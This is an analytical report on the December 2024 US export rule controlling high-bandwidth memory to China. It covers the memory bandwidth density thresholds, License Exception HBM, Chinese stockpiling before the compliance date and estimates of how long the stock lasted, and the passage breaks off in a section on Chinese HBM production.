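# The memory bandwidth density threshold in the December 2024 US export rule on high-bandwidth memory

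## Why the United States came to control high-bandwidth memory, 2022 to 2024

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits beside the processor in almost every advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chip and feeds data to it. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted the sale of HBM to China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS had restricted AI processors since October 2022 but had left HBM largely unrestricted. The 2024 rule uses a new measure, memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a device can transfer per second divided by the area it takes up. The rule covers memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s per mm²).

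### How the memory works

Most computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) in separate chips, which exchange data with the processor through fairly narrow channels on the circuit board. HBM is DRAM built in stacks, as Grunewald and Akula (2026) describe in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. To make a stack, the manufacturer places several DRAM dies (each a single piece of silicon circuitry) on top of one another and connects them with tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. A base die at the bottom handles the traffic between the stack and the processor. In a later packaging step, a company mounts several stacks and a processor side by side on an interposer, a shared layer of silicon that has room for far more wires than a circuit board.

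High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has more bandwidth than conventional memory mainly because it has more data pins. Bandwidth, the amount of data a device can transfer per second, equals the number of data pins times the speed of each pin, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A stack of HBM3, the generation from 2022, has 1,024 data pins that each run at up to 6.4 gigabits per second, which gives 819 GB/s. A common DDR5 server module runs its pins at the same speed but has only 64 data pins, which gives about 51 GB/s.

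An AI chip needs this much bandwidth because, when it generates text for a single user, reading a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from memory takes far longer than computing with them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the figures used here. Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB. To produce each token, roughly a word or part of one, the chip has to read every weight once. Nvidia's H100 reads 3,350 GB/s, so this takes 16 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 4.8 milliseconds. Each weight also needs one multiplication and one addition. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so it finishes all 16 billion in 0.016 milliseconds. The processor therefore spends more than 99% of the time waiting for data, and the model can't exceed about 210 tokens per second. Doubling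 the processor's speed would barely raise this limit. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but reads 4,800 GB/s, which raises the limit to 300 tokens per second by the same calculation.

This is an extreme case, since operators usually serve many users at once and use each weight they read for all of them. On the same figures, the H100 would need to serve roughly 300 users together before arithmetic became the limit. Even then, part of the problem remains, because the chip keeps a separate record of each user's conversation and rereads it for every token. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with Llama-3 8B would need a record of about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights.

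Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken training to the stage in which a model reads a prompt, when the chip processes many tokens in parallel and computing speed, rather than memory bandwidth, is often the limit. But memory has generally become more important over time. According to Ma and Patterson, Nvidia's processors became 80 times faster at one standard kind of arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

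### Generations and makers

The Korean company SK Hynix produced the first HBM in December 2013, working with the US chip designer AMD. AMD's Fiji, a graphics chip mainly for video games, was the first product to use it, in 2015. Data-centre chips began using it in 2016, starting with Nvidia's P100. The table combines Ma and Patterson's figures for each generation with examples of chips, mostly from Patel and Singh. The bandwidths are maximums, and products often run below them.

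| Generation | Year introduced | Maximum bandwidth per stack | Maximum DRAM dies per stack | Chips that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (HBM1) | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 | AMD Fiji |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 | Nvidia P100, V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 12 | Nvidia A100 (80 GB version), Google TPU v5p, Intel Gaudi 3 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 12 | Nvidia H100, AMD MI300X |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | Nvidia H200 and B200, Google Ironwood, Amazon Trainium2 |
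| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | Nvidia Rubin R100 |

Most of these gains came from faster pins. HBM4 instead doubles the number of pins to 2,048 and runs each one slightly slower than a pin in the fastest HBM3E.

Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, account for 97% of the silicon wafers that go into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Grunewald and Akula. The business was small until recently. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because it saw little future in the product, according to *Export Controls and HBM* by the Washington analyst Ray Wang, who puts the whole market at $4 billion in 2023. By the end of 2024, HBM made up about half the cost of an Nvidia H100, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their production until late 2025.

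Chinese memory makers had made the same bet as Samsung and had more trouble recovering from it. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the largest Chinese DRAM maker, had narrowed the gap in ordinary memory but skipped HBM, in Wang's view probably because the market looked limited. It had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2 when the US rule came out, which put it six to eight years behind the leaders. Huawei, whose Ascend line is the best-known family of Chinese AI chips, therefore had no domestic supplier that could match the HBM it bought abroad. Its latest Ascend chips used HBM2 and HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix, and each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks.

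Wang also estimates that Chinese AI chips consumed only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, and that China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. Those two figures are hard to reconcile unless much of the memory was going into storage, and Chinese buyers were stockpiling that year.

### How a US export control works

The Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a code. Advanced chips come under 3A090, and in December 2024 BIS added paragraph 3A090.c to that entry to cover HBM. An exporter must get a licence from BIS before shipping a listed item to certain destinations, but listing an item does not in itself ban its export.

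For HBM those destinations are Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The group, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, has 24 members according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Since 2023, AI processors have also needed licences for many countries outside D:5. A company headquartered in China needs a licence for HBM wherever it takes delivery. In CSIS's example, Huawei can't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

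BIS reviews applications to sell HBM to Chinese buyers under a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. CSIS treats this as a prohibition in practice, which seems fair. Applications from foreign companies operating in China, such as an American or Korean firm with a plant there, get a presumption of approval. BIS can also write licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying if they meet fixed conditions, and it can restrict sales to particular companies or for particular uses even where no country-wide control exists.

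None of this would matter much if it applied only to goods made in the United States, because the Korean firms hold more than 90% of the HBM market. Micron would have lost its Chinese customers to them. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by applying US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS created the version that matters here, for advanced computing, in October 2022. In simplified form it has three conditions:

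- The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.
- The item fits one of the listed control entries, such as 3A090.
- The seller knows, or has reason to know, that the item is going to a covered destination.

Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with US equipment, so their memory already met the first condition. The rule did not cover it because no entry described it, and so it did not meet the second. Once BIS added 3A090.c, the existing rule covered Korean HBM as well.

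### The gap in the 2022 and 2023 rules

One part of the October 2022 controls covered advanced processors and the computers containing them, and the other covered the equipment and factories that make advanced chips. Neither part covered HBM on its own.

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a two-part test for processors in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The first part measured computing speed and required that trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, come to 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which comes to 4,992, just above the threshold. The second part measured how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 GB/s, but BIS told exporters to exclude connections to "volatile memories". Volatile memory loses its contents when the power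 goes off. All DRAM is volatile, including HBM, so the link between a processor and its HBM did not count. A stack of HBM sold separately also fell outside the test, because it does no computing.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with simpler ones. They used total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, and performance density, which divides that speed by the area of the chip. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries. But the new tests all still measured computing, so a separate memory stack still scored zero.

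The controls on factories covered Chinese plants making advanced DRAM, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally defined by a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated circuit features) of 18 nanometres or less. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS acknowledged that this definition had missed HBM, because a factory could fit more memory into the same area by stacking dies without making the circuits any finer. The 2024 rule therefore defines advanced DRAM by the size of the memory cell or by the amount of memory per square millimetre, so a tall stack of older dies can now qualify. The factory controls governed only what Chinese factories could obtain, and did not cover finished stacks from Korea.

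For more than two years, a Chinese company couldn't buy an H100 without a licence that BIS would presumably refuse, but it could buy the kind of memory that goes into one. CSIS reports that Chinese firms acquired "massive volumes" of HBM. Some restrictions on particular users and uses did apply, but CSIS judges that they had no strategic significance. Leaving HBM out of the controls looks odd now, but it probably looked less odd in October 2022, when HBM was still a minor product and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

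One of BIS's two reasons for closing the gap was technical. A faster processor needs faster memory to reach its full performance. BIS called HBM critical to both training AI models and running them at scale. The case is stronger for running them, because a chip may then spend most of its time waiting for data, but training chips use the same HBM stacks and BIS had no practical way to separate the two uses.

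The other reason, which explains the timing and the target, was that Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM. Wang's and CSIS's accounts of Huawei's supply both support this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it meant to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". This aim reflected concerns that BIS had cited since 2022, including Chinese military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

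BIS wanted to make it harder for China to build AI chips, so it aimed the new entry at memory that a Chinese chipmaker could attach to its own processor. It considered the controls on finished products sufficient for HBM already inside them.

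## The December 2024 cutoff and the generations it captures

For the new entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed a definition of HBM that excluded ordinary computer memory and that suppliers could not easily design around. It chose a single ratio, memory bandwidth density, and exporters had to comply with the cutoff of 2 GB/s per mm² from 31 December 2024. A second threshold, 3.3 GB/s per mm², determines which memory above the cutoff can use a licence exception. HBM2 is close to the second threshold, and published accounts of how the rule treats HBM2 differ from the rule's text.

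### How the measure works

A stack that transfers 400 GB/s and measures 10 mm by 10 mm has a memory bandwidth density of 4 GB/s per square millimeter, which is its bandwidth divided by its area. If the stack is already inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the whole package.

The definition covers any DRAM chip above the cutoff, whether or not it meets the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry body for memory specifications, so a supplier can't avoid the control by changing the design slightly and selling it under another name. BIS excluded co-packaged chips whose main function is processing, but it included HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as a control interface. Without that provision, a seller might have argued that an ordinary stack was exempt because its base die is a logic chip.

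BIS set the cutoff by bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack because an AI chip can use many small stacks in place of a few large ones. If the cutoff had been 300 GB/s per stack, a supplier could have replaced one 400 GB/s stack of 100 mm² with two 200 GB/s stacks of 50 mm² each. Neither small stack would have needed a licence, and the AI chip would have had the same bandwidth in the same space. BIS thought this kind of substitution would add little to the cost. It doesn't avoid a density cutoff, because the large stack and the small ones all have a density of 4 GB/s per mm².

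Ordinary memory is far below the cutoff of 2 GB/s per mm². A DDR5 server module spreads its 51 GB/s over eight or more chips, so each chip handles at most 6.4 GB/s. A chip would have to be smaller than 3.2 mm² to exceed the cutoff at that bandwidth, and real DDR5 chips are many times larger.

### Where each generation falls

BIS wrote that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded 2 GB/s per mm², but it did not publish the areas behind that statement or list the generations below 3.3. The Next Platform, a trade site about high-end computing, estimated the densities of two generations in *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*. The site assumed that the memory chips in a stack measure between 100 and 125 mm², and it acknowledged that it didn't know the areas BIS had used. It put HBM2 at about 3.1, using the smaller area, and HBM2E at 3.7 to 4.6.

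The table extends this calculation to later generations, using the same two areas and Ma and Patterson's maximum bandwidths. The last two columns give the area at which a stack's density would drop to each threshold, so they don't depend on any estimate of the stack's actual area.

| Generation | Maximum bandwidth per stack | Density on 100 mm² | Density on 125 mm² | Area at which density is 3.3 | Area at which density is 2 |
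|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 | 128 GB/s | no estimate | no estimate | 39 mm² | 64 mm² |
| HBM2 | 307 GB/s | 3.07 | 2.46 | 93 mm² | 154 mm² |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 4.61 | 3.69 | 140 mm² | 231 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 8.19 | 6.55 | 248 mm² | 410 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,254 GB/s | 12.54 | 10.03 | 380 mm² | 627 mm² |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 20.48 | 16.38 | 621 mm² | 1,024 mm² |

HBM1 has no estimate because its dies held far less memory and were probably much smaller than 100 mm². The newest stacks may be somewhat larger than 125 mm², but an HBM3 stack would have to be about twice that size for its bandwidth density to fall to 3.3, and an HBM4 stack about five times that size.

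Two HBM2 products could fall on opposite sides of the second threshold, 3.3 GB/s per mm², if their areas or pin speeds differ. At HBM2's maximum bandwidth of 307 GB/s, its bandwidth density is 3.07 on 100 mm² and 3.34 on 92 mm². With pins running at 2 gigabits per second, HBM2 transfers 256 GB/s, which gives a density of 2.78 on the same 92 mm².

The rule also leaves some doubt about which bandwidth to use. For processors, BIS tells exporters to calculate speed at its theoretical maximum and to assume the highest figure the manufacturer advertises, but it gives no such instruction for memory. An HBM2E stack of 110 mm² scores 4.19 at full speed, but would score 3.26 if the maker limited its pins to 2.8 gigabits per second. BIS might well reject the lower figure, particularly if the buyer could restore the full speed.

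### The 3.3 line and License Exception HBM

License Exception HBM lets suppliers ship some HBM to China without applying to BIS. It is limited to stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm², because BIS considered denser memory too sensitive. The main conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, section 740.25 of the export regulations, are these:

- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that includes South Korea. It can't have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country.
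- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and no other rule may bar it from receiving the memory. This excludes Huawei, which is on the Entity List, BIS's list of companies subject to special restrictions.
- The exporter must ship the memory straight to the site that will package it with a processor. Distributors can't take part, and the only intermediaries allowed are freight forwarders and customs agents hired by the packaging site.
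- The packaging can't take place at a facility in Macau or a D:5 country that also produces advanced chips.
- The finished chip must stay within the performance limits for uncontrolled processors.

The last condition does the most to keep this memory out of powerful AI hardware. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600, about a third of the Nvidia A100's, always meets it. A faster chip meets it only if its performance density is low, which means spreading the computing over more silicon. No data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more can qualify. A narrow exception covers packaging work that a separate temporary licence already permits.

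The parties account for the memory differently depending on who owns the packaging site. A site whose owner is based in the United States or an allied country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to their designer. Any other site, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks in them before sending them to the buyer. The binding text provides for both kinds of site, although BIS's introduction to the rule describes the exception as if it covered only American and allied packaging companies.

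If the exporter's count differs by more than 1% from the number of stacks it shipped, the exporter must find out why before it delivers the chips or sends more memory to the designer or the packaging site. If it can't explain the difference, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the difference. On a shipment of 100,000 stacks, up to 1,000 could go missing without triggering this procedure, enough for 125 chips with eight stacks each.

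Ordinary waste could also trigger it. Grunewald and Akula assume that only 70% of Chinese AI chips work after packaging. If a site with that failure rate threw the faulty chips away, the shortfall would be far above 1%, and the exporter would need good records to show that nobody had diverted the memory. BIS expected the exception to produce about 10 reports a year.

### Exports outside the exception

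A supplier that can't meet these conditions needs a licence, and an application to sell to a Chinese buyer faces the presumption of denial. The supplier also can't use the exceptions that allow some less powerful AI processors into China. BIS excluded stand-alone HBM from those exceptions because it feared that buyers would divert the memory into more advanced chips.

Foreign companies operating in China can also use a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that requires no application. It lets a company with a plant in China, but with its headquarters and parent elsewhere, receive HBM for work such as assembly, inspection and testing. The ultimate user normally has to be outside China and the other restricted destinations, and can't be Chinese-owned. BIS dropped that requirement for HBM built into products that are not themselves controlled AI hardware, because some consumer electronics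 may contain HBM.

BIS drafted this licence rather carelessly. The introduction to the rule describes the licence as lasting one year, but it expires on 31 December 2026, two years after exporters had to start complying. The licence also cites the paragraph that requires licences for AI processors, although the requirement for HBM is in a different paragraph. This is presumably a mistake, since BIS listed 3A090.c among the goods the licence covers.

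*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued that November, did not extend the licence. It amended ten parts of the export regulations, but not part 736, which contains the licence. Unless BIS has moved the date in a separate order, the licence ends on 31 December 2026.

### Whether the rule allows HBM2

An exporter needs a licence for any HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2, which includes HBM2, and 3.3 is only the ceiling for the exception. CSIS and The Next Platform both misstate the rule. CSIS wrote that the country-wide control begins at 3.3 and that less advanced HBM faced restrictions only on particular users and uses. The Next Platform wrote that HBM exported to China had to be below 3.3, and did not mention the cutoff at 2.

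A seller that doesn't know what will happen to the memory needs a licence unless it can meet every condition of the exception. A Korean supplier can't sell HBM2 to a distributor in Shenzhen without a licence, even if it believes that the stacks will go into network equipment. If the rule controlled only particular uses, the supplier would need a licence only if it knew, or had reason to know, of a prohibited one.

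CSIS was closer to the truth about the outcome. Government officials told it they intended to allow HBM2 exports to China with strict checks, which is roughly what the exception does. Their statement also suggests that at least some HBM2 scored below 3.3 in BIS's calculations. The statement is stronger evidence than the agreement between CSIS and The Next Platform about which generations qualify, because CSIS took that part from The Next Platform. However, the officials' intention wouldn't help an exporter whose HBM2 stack came out at 3.34.

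The exception limits how powerful the finished chip can be, so a Chinese designer that is allowed to receive HBM2 could put it in a modest AI chip. CSIS also wrote that buyers couldn't use this memory for AI or put it in AI chips, which is stricter than the exception.

### Criticisms of the level

HBM2 is old, but it would still be useful to a Chinese chipmaker that couldn't get anything better. Eight stacks at full speed provide about 2,460 GB/s, nearly three-quarters of the bandwidth of Nvidia's H100. A company that replaced HBM2E with the same number of HBM2 stacks would lose a third of its bandwidth, a significant but manageable loss. The 3.3 line doesn't prevent this. The protection comes from the conditions on the buyer and the finished chip, which depend on accurate records and on BIS having enough staff to check them. Grunewald and Akula describe BIS's enforcement as heavily resource-constrained.

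Using package area creates a different problem, because a larger package lowers the score without making the memory any slower. One HBM2 stack in a package of 160 mm² would score 1.92 and fall outside 3A090.c. An HBM3 stack would need a package of just over 410 mm² to fall outside it. A chipmaker would benefit only if it could remove the stack afterwards or connect the whole package to a processor at close to full speed, and neither would be easy. Grunewald and Akula report evasion that relied instead on the exclusion for co-packaged chips.

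They argue more broadly that the United States should regularly audit Chinese capabilities and set its controls by the best chips and tools that China can realistically make in large quantities. Allowing exports above that level relieves shortages that China can't fix itself, and blocking exports below it gives up sales for little benefit.

In December 2024 the 3.3 line matched this principle fairly well by generation, since CXMT was making HBM2. It matched less well by quantity, because CXMT had only recently begun mass production and imports could have filled a real gap in supply. Grunewald and Akula wrote in February 2026 that CXMT was still making HBM2 but was reportedly skipping a generation. Their best guess was that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million dies that year, mainly HBM3, enough for some 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100.

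That estimate, which they call highly uncertain, works only if "dies" means finished stacks. With eight stacks per chip and 70% of the chips working, 7 million stacks are enough for about 610,000 chips, while 7 million individual dies, at eight to a stack, are enough for fewer than 80,000. If the higher figure is right, there might soon be a case under their principle for letting China buy more than HBM2, but if the lower one is right, imported HBM3 would still relieve a severe shortage.

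Even on the higher figure, Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese production to fall far short of demand, so their principle gives little support for loosening the rule yet. Their recommendations concern chipmaking equipment, stockpiling, sanctions on particular companies and smuggling, and would leave the thresholds at 2 and 3.3.

### Amendments since 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the cutoff at 2 when it reprinted 3A090.c six weeks later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), but it changed the separate definition of advanced DRAM that governs what Chinese factories can obtain. The December definition had relied on an industry roadmap's theoretical figures for 18-nanometre memory, and BIS found that these missed some chips it had meant to cover. It therefore lowered the threshold for memory density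 from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per mm² and raised the limit on the area of a memory cell from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres. It also added a criterion for dies with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections that HBM uses.

This change also slightly narrowed License Exception HBM. The exception bars packaging at Chinese facilities that produce advanced chips, and more memory plants now met that description. BIS did not change its wording. The exception's online version, dated February 2025, still had the 3.3 ceiling and listed no amendment after the original rule.

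The November 2026 rule is harder to dismiss as a source of changes, because it amended the parts of the regulations that contain the control list and the exception. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists four main changes, none of which concerns HBM. They deal with remote access to data centres, licences for five more countries, the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers, and the repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

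## Stockpiling before the rule applied and how long the stock lasted

Chinese companies spent most of 2024 buying HBM in anticipation of US controls. By the most widely cited estimate, they accumulated 13 million stacks, more than half of which arrived in the 29 days between the rule's issue and the date exporters had to comply. The stock supplied the HBM for most of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 and some of it in 2026. Chinese memory makers were still not producing HBM in volume when the stock ran down.

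### Signals and purchases in 2024

Chinese companies began buying before the US had announced any controls on HBM. According to CSIS, CXMT reportedly started acquiring equipment to make HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had suggested that HBM was a logical next target. *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*, an August article in Asia Business Daily, cites an unnamed source as saying that these companies began buying Samsung's HBM early that year. Grunewald and Akula write that the US government had been signalling the controls for nine months before the rule, which would mean since about March.

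In late July Reuters reported that the next round of controls would probably cover HBM, and by early August the press was describing bulk purchases. News organisations expected the rule within the month, but BIS did not issue it until 2 December.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the rule effective that same day but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls. It allowed no delay for some other provisions, including new guidance on warning signs of a suspicious order. Some later accounts give the wrong date for the HBM controls. For example, The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) gives 2 January 2025 as the date the ban took effect. The Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, gives 31 December.

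### Where the figure of 13 million stacks comes from

The source in Asia Business Daily's report said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the same share in December. Ray Wang estimated 20%. The estimates may cover different periods, and converting either share into a number of stacks would require knowing Samsung's total HBM sales. The August source said the quantity was hard to estimate.

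Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, later published a figure of 13 million stacks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gave this as Huawei's stock alone, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in the September SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, gave it as the total for China. According to their breakdown, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month before the compliance date, and the other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

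Grunewald and Akula describe the same total differently. They write that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement and that Chinese firms bought another 7 million afterwards. They appear to have got the 6 million by subtracting 7 million from the 13 million total, which would wrongly count the 1.6 million stacks from other channels as direct Samsung sales. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown, Samsung directly supplied only 4.4 million stacks outside the final month.

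If Samsung shipped the 4.4 million evenly over the first eleven months of 2024, the estimated 7 million in December would be about 17 times its monthly average. Samsung could have shipped that many only from a large inventory, which is plausible because it was struggling to sell HBM to Nvidia. But the estimate comes from one private firm, and Samsung refuses to discuss its customers.

It is hard to estimate the stockpile from Samsung's accounts. If the other estimates are roughly right, HBM stockpiling can't be the main reason the company's sales in China rose by 54% in 2024, to 64.9 trillion won ($45.8 billion), although the Korea Times reports that analysts widely attributed the growth to it. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion. At $1 billion, all 11.4 million would have cost about $1.6 billion, a tenth of the $16 billion increase. Even at a much higher price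 per stack, most of the growth would have to come from something else, such as the rise of about 63% in Samsung's average memory price that year.

SemiAnalysis's conversion from stacks to chips is correct if every chip works after packaging. At eight stacks for each Ascend 910C, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million chips. If only 70% work, as Grunewald and Akula assume for 2026, the same stock yields about 1.14 million working chips.

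### The charge that the rule came too late

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's analysis, counts the delay among the greatest weaknesses of US export controls. The United States and its allies update their rules about once a year, while Chinese companies respond much faster and will take large risks at short notice. Huawei had also built up a multiyear stock of US chips before the United States tightened its restrictions on the company in 2020. Allen accepts that time to stockpile limits the damage to sellers and their Chinese customers, but thinks it also helps China become self-sufficient.

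Jordan Schneider called the late release "deeply harmful" in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a discussion with Allen and Patel recorded the day BIS issued the rule. He predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Grunewald and Akula want future controls to come with minimal notice, even if some allies haven't agreed to them.

The usual defence of the delay is that allies need time. Allen himself said in that discussion that officials had to settle the rule among several US departments, listen to industry, and negotiate with other governments, particularly Japan and the Netherlands. Without those governments' cooperation, foreign companies could replace American suppliers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the same point a few days later, saying she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

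This argument is much stronger for the parts of the rule that cover chipmaking equipment, since Japan and the Netherlands make a great deal of it. For HBM, the existing foreign direct product rule was enough to cover the Korean makers, so BIS could probably have issued the HBM entry on its own months earlier and left the equipment for later. Doing so would have risked annoying South Korea, whose help BIS needs to catch diverted memory, but BIS didn't need Korean legislation.

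Consultation also does little to explain the last 29 days, because BIS had already settled the text. Patel's explanation was that an immediate ban would have left Samsung with unsold inventory. When the United States restricted Nvidia's AI chips, Nvidia could sell them elsewhere because of a global shortage. Samsung couldn't do that with its older HBM2E, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted it.

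Patel's point explains why Samsung would want a delay, but it also strengthens the case against granting one. If the stacks had few other buyers, most of them would have stayed in Samsung's warehouses without the extra month. BIS spared an allied country's company a loss of perhaps $1 billion or more, but it also let the control's intended targets get the memory.

Keeping the planned rule secret for longer might have prevented less stockpiling than the critics suppose. Chinese companies had reason to expect controls on HBM once the United States restricted AI processors in 2022, and going by the dates above, some were buying before the government gave any clear signal. They also needed some of this memory immediately. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, which would have used at least 2 million stacks.

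### When the stock ran out

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, so Huawei's output would fall by more than half from 805,000 chips in 2025. Memory would be the limit, since they estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks but had not asked for lithography tools.

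The research group Epoch AI modelled the stock in more detail in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip production. The analysis starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks, so it can't confirm that number, but it estimates how long such a stock would last. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of chips work after packaging. The table gives Epoch AI's figures converted into stacks of 16 GB.

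| Epoch AI's account of the stock | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Total held by Chinese companies | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. At the pace shown in the two middle rows, which cover late 2024 and all of 2025, they would last about five months. Epoch AI's estimate of the remainder is larger by enough for another 150,000 chips, because it assumes that smuggled HBM replaced some of the stock that would have been used in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026.

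The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the compliance delay's effect. Huawei's share of the 7 million stacks would be 5.6 million, enough for 560,000 working 910Cs, or about 70% of a year's production at the 2025 rate. Without those stacks, Huawei would have had 4.8 million to cover a period in which it used 7.6 million, and would probably have run short in the second half of 2025. This is an upper estimate of the delay's effect, since buyers who expected an immediate ban might have bought more in the autumn.

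Huawei's output did not collapse in 2026 as SemiAnalysis had forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it nearly doubled.

| Source of memory | Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stock, including stacks saved by smuggling in 2025 | None left | 430,000 chips |
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | 240,000 chips |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Not included | 80,000 chips |
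| Other memory | Not included | 750,000 chips |
| Total | About 300,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |

Half of that total is a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably has no HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of DRAM that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and Huawei designed it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less. Patel and colleagues had considered this kind of substitute and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. They were wrong to leave it out of the forecast, though the chip's existence is good evidence that HBM was scarce.

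Excluding those chips, Huawei made about 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than its 2025 total of 800,000, and more than half of them depended on the old stock. So the forecast was right about the bottleneck but placed it too early. Epoch AI's numbers are estimates for an unfinished year, although the 2026 total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own expectations.

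Reports from autumn 2026 suggest the stock was gone or nearly gone. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). Cambricon, a rival Chinese chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, also said in September that the company couldn't meet even domestic demand, according to *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet SETN. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's sales then fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM.

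The price rises are weaker evidence than they look, because memory had become more expensive everywhere. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei's instruction to its customers is harder to explain by the general rise in prices, because a company with millions of stacks in storage would have little reason to give it.

### Chinese HBM as a replacement

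According to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT had probably bought enough equipment in advance to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 without serious obstacles. Estimates of how much HBM it would make in 2026 differ widely, partly because they use different units.

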